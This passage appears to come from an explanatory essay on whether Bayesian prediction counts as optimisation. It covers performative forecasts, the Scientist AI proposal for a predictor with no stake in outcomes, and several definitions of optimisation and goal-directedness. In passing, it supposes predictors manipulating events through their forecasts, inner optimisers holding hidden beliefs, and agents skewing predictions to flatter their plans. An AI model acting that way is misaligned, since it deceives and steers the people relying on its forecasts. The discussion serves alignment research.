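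- In Imps, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she believes with probability x that the first child is there, each of the others comes out with a chance of 1 − 0.5x.

Every forecast is stable in Leap, but Bob's expected Brier score is x(1 − x), which is lowest if he is certain of success or failure. In Promotion, 0.5 is both stable and optimal. Imps is the most troubling case, because Emily can reduce her total error by denying what she sees. If she believes that there is a child in front of her, the best she can do for the other ten children is to give each a probability of one half, and her squared errors add up to 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child there, she can be certain that the others will come out, and her total squared error is only 1.

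Log loss is infinite for assigning probability zero to the visible child, but it still rewards assigning that child a low probability. Assigning 0.06 to the visible child and 0.97 to each of the others has an expected total loss of 4.16 nats, compared with 6.93 for accepting the evidence. Greaves concluded that treating accuracy as the only goal of belief seems to justify plainly irrational beliefs.

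Konek and Levinstein reply that we should distinguish between being in a state of belief and the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Acts are good if they make the world match our desires, whereas beliefs are good if they match the world. Taking the bribe is therefore the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy, but it puts Emily in an irrational state, because she knows that different beliefs would fit the world better.

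This reply needs an extra principle. If Emily were certain that no child was there and estimated accuracy from her own probabilities, strict propriety guarantees that she would rate her own beliefs as the most accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy from the chances she knows, even when her own probabilities differ from them. They admit that this principle is not fully general, because someone could invent a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves.

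Their account permits Bob any degree of confidence but requires Alice's to be exactly 0.5. In effect, it requires beliefs that are performatively stable, whereas judging acts would require beliefs that are performatively optimal. They accept that their account sometimes makes people less accurate than they could have been. They compare this to choosing a birthday present. You could guarantee that your partner wants her present by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want them, but that is not a good way to choose.

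Sometimes no belief state is rational. Suppose Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her confidence that she'll be promoted is below one half, and certain not to otherwise. If her confidence is below one half, she knows that being certain of promotion would be more accurate, and if it is one half or higher, she knows that being certain she won't be promoted would be. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and say that the fault lies with the world, not with their account.

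Their distinction gives a good reason to prefer the newspaper's forecast of 0.6 to one of 0.825, since only 0.6 matches the chance it produces. But it defends Bayesian updating as a way of fitting beliefs to the world, not of achieving the lowest possible loss. It also doesn't help with Demski's manipulator, whose forecasts could match the chances perfectly while its messages made the world harder to predict.

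### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Some AI researchers want to build a predictor that has no incentive to influence events. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a predictor, called Scientist AI, which would use Bayesian methods and have no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the proposal and discuss in detail the incentive to influence events.

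They would train the predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior on a fixed set of data. The training may not reward or select a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. This rules out even choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their errors after release. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but causing those effects cannot improve its score. In the four-day example, the data would have been complete before the manipulator wrote its first message, so the manipulator's weight would have stayed at 0.001.

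For performative predictions, Bengio and colleagues treat the release of a forecast as an intervention in the world. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system released each possible forecast, and the system looks for one that remains correct after its release. For the concert, that forecast is 0.6. If there are several such forecasts, as in Leap, choosing one means choosing what happens. Code separate from the predictor makes this choice by explicit rules that people can inspect, though somebody still has to decide on the rules. If there are none, as in the harsher version of Alice's case, the system can release the forecast with the smallest discrepancy.

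Wei Dai's objection applies here too, since training might produce an inner optimiser that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues respond by bounding the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They multiply the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss by the factor by which training could increase that fraction. They argue that the fraction is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that the factor is small because training never rewards harmful effects. They support both claims with plausibility arguments rather than measurements. They also acknowledge that an inner optimiser could hold beliefs that never appear in the system's explanations, but argue that it would still have to make coordinated errors to be dangerous.

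*AI Safety* (2026) describes the same training method as removing the incentive to manipulate people or acquire influence. It recommends using the predictor as a safeguard alongside independent checks and operational controls. If an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the consequences, and the system would compare them with safety limits before allowing the installation.

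The fixed data protect only a single round of training. Bengio and colleagues allow the data for a later round to include people's records of what happened after the predictor's answers were released. The later posterior would then reweight hypotheses using events that the earlier forecasts had helped cause, which is the situation Demski described. The danger should be smaller than in his example, because the hypotheses in this design are models of the world and have no logs of their own to write to. They could influence events only through the combined forecast, where a hypothesis with little weight has little effect.

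## What "optimise" means in theories of agency

A predictor with no incentive to influence events may still count as optimising something, depending on what the word means. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes most optimisation as using a function to score the members of some space and choosing one that scores highly. It also mentions, in passing, "restricted subclasses of optimization, like induction". A year later, Demski added the footnote in which he doubted that Bayesian updates optimise anything in a clear sense. Other writers on agency have proposed more exact definitions, and we can test each on the woman with the bent coin.

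### How small a target

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures optimisation by "how small a target is being hit". He ranks the possible outcomes by preference and finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that share, so a share of one eighth gives three bits.

Suppose the woman's coin is A, and the possible outcomes are the weights she could give A, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Higher weights are better because they bring her forecast closer to 0.8. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives A a weight of 16/17. One seventeenth of the possible weights are at least as high, so the update scores log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits. If the coin is instead fair, weights nearer to one half are better. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, A's weight is within a millionth of one. Nearly every other weight would have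 been better, so the score is practically zero.

We could instead rank the weights by F, which is the average loss plus the divergence from the prior. The posterior minimises F, so no other weight is as good as the Bayesian one and the score is infinite. Bayes' rule itself doesn't include a ranking, so we can't use it to decide which of these figures to use.

Yudkowsky recognises that an observer may have to infer a system's preferences from its behaviour. He thinks that treating something as an optimiser is worthwhile only if this shortens the total description of its behaviour and no better description avoids the idea. If a coin always lands heads, for example, we don't need to add that it wants to. Likewise, someone who can see the woman's tosses can calculate her weights from the formula, and learns nothing more by supposing she has a goal. But someone who knows that the coin is A and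 can't see the tosses can't predict her weights step by step, but can predict that nearly all the weight will be on A after 100 tosses. Yudkowsky thinks that talk of optimisation is most useful in this situation, where we can foresee a narrow result but not the route to it. He adds that its usefulness depends on what the observer knows.

A reader objected that the measure counts outcomes that did not happen. If every optimiser achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimiser was involved, even though chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

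### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each and keeps a good one, as when a program tests many settings for a neural network. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. Each decision affects both the result and the options that remain, and we have to imagine paths the process never took to judge how well it did.

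Bayesian updating looks like selection if we consider the hypotheses. They form an explicit list, each gets a score on every toss, and no score depends on the weights. But the learner is more like a controller in that she never has to choose one hypothesis, and all her forecasts count towards her cumulative loss.

Demski considered drawing the line here, between processes where only the end result matters and those where every step does. He put the multi-armed bandit on the control side. This is the problem of a gambler who plays several slot machines with unknown payouts. Her choices don't change the machines, but each play wins or loses money. She learns only about the machine she plays, so she must sometimes try an unpromising one to learn more about it. The woman with the coin doesn't face this dilemma, because she sees how well both hypotheses predicted the toss whatever she forecasts.

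Demski was not satisfied with this line either, because natural selection seems to be selection even though every generation counts. He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be ways of analysing a thing more than kinds of thing. On that reading, both apply to the woman. Her plan for the second toss is the best available when judged by her own prior, but if the actual coin is fair, it does worse than ignoring the first toss. Demski thought that people who mix up selection and control often confuse a model with the world in this way.

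### Does the rule search?

He was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimiser only if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score well on an objective represented explicitly within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser under this definition, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself does none.

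To apply Bayes' rule, the woman multiplies each weight by its likelihood and rescales the results, without comparing alternative weightings. When she could record her weights only in tenths, she searched by calculating F for several weightings and keeping the one with the lowest value. If she recorded her weights in thousandths, her forecasts would be almost identical to those of an exact Bayesian, but by this definition she would still be an optimiser and the exact Bayesian would not.

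Bayes' rule reweights each hypothesis in proportion to its likelihood. This is not a search, even with the likelihood as the score, because a search looks for the elements that score highest. After heads, heads and tails, coin B still has a weight of 0.2. If the woman then discarded B and forecast with A alone, she would have completed a search, but she would no longer be following Bayes' rule.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that any system arguably has a "behavioral objective", an objective that its behaviour appears to optimise. A bottle cap's might be to behave like a bottle cap. This is a version of the earlier objection that any rule minimises something, and one way to avoid it is to require that an optimiser perform a search. They do not claim to know that search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to push the world consistently in one direction.

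Demski thinks the requirement leaves out too much. A plant achieves complicated things with no apparent search, and a guided missile might track its target with a model and steer by a formula. Like the missile, exact Bayesian updating uses models and a formula, but it doesn't steer anything.

### Disturbing the weights

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by how it behaves, whatever happens inside it. Such a system has "a tendency to evolve" towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and it keeps this tendency when disturbed. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because it does not return to its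 orbit after being knocked out of it. Neither is a table of moving billiard balls, which will come to rest in different places if someone moves one of them.

We can do the same to the woman's weights. Suppose the coin is A and she has seen two heads, so A has a weight of 0.941. Someone then changes A's weight in her records to 0.001. She needs nine more heads than tails to bring it back above 0.99, which takes an average of 15 tosses. She would also recover from a weight of one in a billion, but more slowly. If someone sets the weight to exactly zero, however, it stays there, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Flint allows for such limits. He says that every optimising system has an outer edge beyond which it no longer returns, and that a system pushed past it "dies".

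The square-root program recovers by correcting its guess by an amount that depends on how wrong the guess is, so the error shrinks. Bayes' rule instead multiplies or divides A's odds by four on each toss, whatever the odds are. The intruder reduced A's odds by a factor of about 16,000, and after every later toss they are still lower by that factor than they would have been without the intruder. A's weight recovers only because the evidence for A eventually becomes so strong that this factor makes no visible difference.

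The learner and the coin together therefore return to the target. Flint would accept this, since he argues that we should look at the whole system rather than look for one part that does the optimising. But whether the whole counts as an optimising system then depends on the coin. If the coin is fair, the weights swing between A and B indefinitely and there is no target to return to. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the weight returns to A, taking 45 tosses on average after the same interference. Yet A is a worse forecast than a blend of A and B, because its expected loss is higher.

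A learner who moves her weights only a very small, constant fraction of the way towards the Bayesian posterior at each update behaves more like the square-root program. If an intruder changes her weights while she is predicting a fair coin, they drift back towards one half, unless he has set one of them to zero. By this test, she optimises the combined forecast in a case where the exact Bayesian does not.

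Flint also considers whether a small change can give an optimising system a new target without stopping it from optimising. Someone could do this by swapping coin A for coin B. But if the woman has already tossed A 100 times, she will typically have 60 more heads than tails and will need about 100 tosses of B before the weights are even again.

### Goals that help us predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance, and we can take it towards a system that neither searches through options nor recovers from disturbances. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. A system is goal-directed to the extent that its choices are "well-predicted by the hypothesis" that it is optimising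 some utility function.

To calculate this, they find the most random behaviour that achieves each level of expected utility the system could reach. They score each of these behaviours as a prediction of the system's real behaviour, using average log probability, then take the best score and subtract the score for predicting that all the options are equally likely. In their example, a mouse moves towards some cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction scores −0.50 and predicting an even split scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options.

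Suppose the woman is equally likely to have A or B, and after the first toss she must choose 0.32, 0.5 or 0.68 as her forecast for heads. Her utility is minus the log loss on the second toss. Using Bayes' rule, she always picks the best option, 0.68 after a head and 0.32 after a tail, so she scores ln 3, or 1.10 nats, which is the maximum for three options.

We get the same figure if her utility is the Brier score or any other strictly proper score, because they all rank the same forecast first. We also get it for the perverse rule that divides each weight by the likelihood. That rule forecasts 0.32 after a head, which is always the worst of the three forecasts, but reliably choosing the worst also counts as a sign of a goal under this measure. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a negative score for behaviour that does worse than chance, which would distinguish the two rules.

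If the coin is actually fair, the best forecast is 0.5, which the woman never makes. Her two possible forecasts tie for worst. Among the behaviours that the measure considers, the one that best predicts hers is now a random choice between these two forecasts, as if she wanted a high loss. This gives her actual choice a probability of one half, compared with one third for a blind guess, so her goal-directedness is ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats. With the suggested change of sign, it would be −0.41 nats.

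MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. The woman's forecasts affect her score but not her coin, so her measured goal-directedness towards making the coin land heads is zero. Ordinary Bayesian updating may likewise be directed at a good score without being directed at any state of the world outside the learner, a distinction the other definitions leave vague.

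*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that such measures cannot be objective and show only how well a formal model fits the system. One difficulty is how finely to specify the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stave off hunger. The tie between log loss and the Brier score is an example of this difficulty, and in this case no number of the woman's forecasts after clear evidence would resolve it.

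### Why prediction gets its direction for free

In the comments on *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski came closest to answering his own question. The essay had suggested that an agent that asks both how to maximise utility and how to maximise accuracy is really two agents with different goals. A commenter thought this made prediction sound too much like agency, because an ordinary sequence predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to increase accuracy, rather than searching through possible ways of thinking for the most accurate one. Demski agreed and said he had over-dramatised the point. He still said the predictor optimises in a broad sense, because it follows a gradient towards accuracy, but he called it completely myopic, meaning that it never plans ahead.

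A gradient measures how much a small change in each hypothesis's weight would alter the loss. If hypothesis h assigned probability p_h(x) to an observation x, and the combined Bayesian forecast assigned it p̄, a small increase in the weight of h reduces the forecast's log loss on x at a rate of p_h(x)/p̄. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by this rate, so it moves the weights in a direction that would have improved the combined forecast of x.

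To see the myopia, suppose a friend knows which coin the woman has and offers to tell her before the second toss if she announces a 0.2 probability of heads for the first. Under her prior, that forecast would raise her expected loss on the first toss by 0.223 nats. Knowing the coin would lower her expected loss by 0.126 on the second toss, 0.092 on the third and 0.067 on the fourth, or 0.286 in all, so she should accept if she wants to minimise her expected loss over the four tosses. Bayes' rule supplies the probabilities for this calculation, but the calculation isn't part of the rule, and the Bayesian forecast for the first toss is still 0.5. If she accepts, she is using her beliefs to choose an action, and the forecast she announces is no longer what she believes.

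The essay gives a reason why prediction can work without planning. Demski claims that learning requires a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. Prediction gets this direction "for free" because, when the coin lands heads, the woman knows what every hypothesis forecast and what each should have forecast, so she can shift weight towards those that gave heads a higher probability.

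Learning how to act is harder. Suppose she plays one of two slot machines and wins 60p. She doesn't know whether the other would have paid more, so she can't tell whether to play the first one more or less often. If she made many moves before the money arrived, she also doesn't know which of them earned it. In Demski's solution, she first learns to predict how much each action will pay, which she can do because the actual payout shows whether her prediction was too high or too low. She then uses these predictions to judge her actions.

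He described this part of the essay as intuitive and conjectural, and he noted exceptions. Policy-gradient methods credit a reward to all the actions that came before it and rely on the errors cancelling out. He thought this works only if the learner keeps returning to the same situations, and that it makes learning much noisier. Evolution also gets its direction without extra computation, from the number of offspring each genome leaves, but an animal can't use that to learn within its lifetime.

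If the two-stage picture is right, the myopia of prediction is useful. An agent that could adjust its predictions to suit its plans might make those plans look better than they are. Demski therefore thought the predicting part needs protection from the rest of the agent. He was uneasy about this, because a capable agent should be able to decide what to think about and how, as people do when working on a hard problem. He guessed that this freedom does people only limited harm because they can't fully choose what to believe.

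### The search that produced the rule

A search can produce a procedure that doesn't itself search. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. The proof that the Bayesian plan has the lowest expected loss compares it with every alternative, but someone who follows the plan doesn't repeat that comparison.

Training a predictor shows the separation more clearly. Suppose a program stores one number, q, the probability it gives to heads on a second toss after heads on the first. A training procedure draws coins at random from equal numbers of A and B, tosses each twice, and adjusts q to reduce the average log loss. If each adjustment adds 4 × (0.68 − q) to the log odds of q, the forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.673, then 0.679, then 0.680. The program has then reached the Bayesian forecast, although it contains no hypotheses, no weights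 and no instruction to apply Bayes' rule.

The result follows from the proof about expected accuracy. Average loss over many training tasks is an expected loss with the task frequencies as the prior, so the forecaster with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian one for that prior. Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out this argument for neural networks with memory in 2019, and in 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks came close to the Bayesian forecast. How close a network comes depends on whether it is flexible enough to represent that forecast and whether training reaches it.

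The training procedure is an optimiser by most of the definitions above. It searches for a value of q that scores well on an explicit objective, and if someone overwrites q with 0.3, further training brings it back to 0.68. The finished program doesn't search, and if someone overwrites q after training has ended, q stays at 0.3. If the coins start coming from a bag with one A for every four Bs, the best forecast after a head falls to 0.5, but the program still gives 0.68.

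A longer sequence needs more than one stored number, but it still needs no search. For coins A and B, the Bayesian forecast depends only on d, the number of heads minus the number of tails:

(0.8 × 4^d + 0.2) / (4^d + 1)

A program could keep count of d and look up the answer in a table. It would make the same forecasts as a program that updated two weights, or one that searched for the weights that minimise F. A trained network might do any of these, so we can't tell from its forecasts alone whether it is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

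### One word or several

The definitions lead to different verdicts on exact Bayesian updating.

| Definition of optimising | Does Bayesian updating qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a small target (Yudkowsky) | It depends on how we rank the outcomes | Two heads from coin A give 4.1 bits, but 55 heads in 100 fair tosses give almost none |
| Selection (*Selection vs Control*) | Partly | It scores every hypothesis but never chooses one |
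| Control (*Selection vs Control*) | Partly | Every forecast counts, but forecasts don't normally affect later options |
| Internal search for a high score (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | It calculates one weighting and compares it with no others |
| Returning to a target after a disturbance (Flint) | Yes, if one hypothesis is closest to the truth and has a positive weight | The weight returns to that hypothesis, even where a blend would predict better |
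| Having a goal that predicts its behaviour (MacDermott and colleagues) | Yes, if the prior matches the source of the coins | Every strictly proper score predicts the forecasts equally well |

There is a case for using one word for all of these, because separate words would make it harder to ask Flint's question of what a program that solves an equation has in common with a team of people building a house. The differences can also be matters of degree. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a few kinds of disturbance, and a robot that pushes the ball there recovers from many more. In *Defining optimization*, a description of its work, a research group argues that a general definition is worth looking for because the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to strongly optimise their environment. The group also reports that people tend to feel they know optimisation when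 they see it, but have found it hard to define.

Demski argued for splitting the concept of optimisation into selection and control because people who confuse the two judge algorithms by the wrong standard, though he did not want to reserve the word for either. Bayesian updating supports his argument. If we call it an optimiser because its weights recover from a disturbance, we will be right about most cases in which one hypothesis is true. But if we then expect it to behave as if it searches for accurate forecasts, we will wrongly expect it to find the even blend of A and B when the coin is fair.
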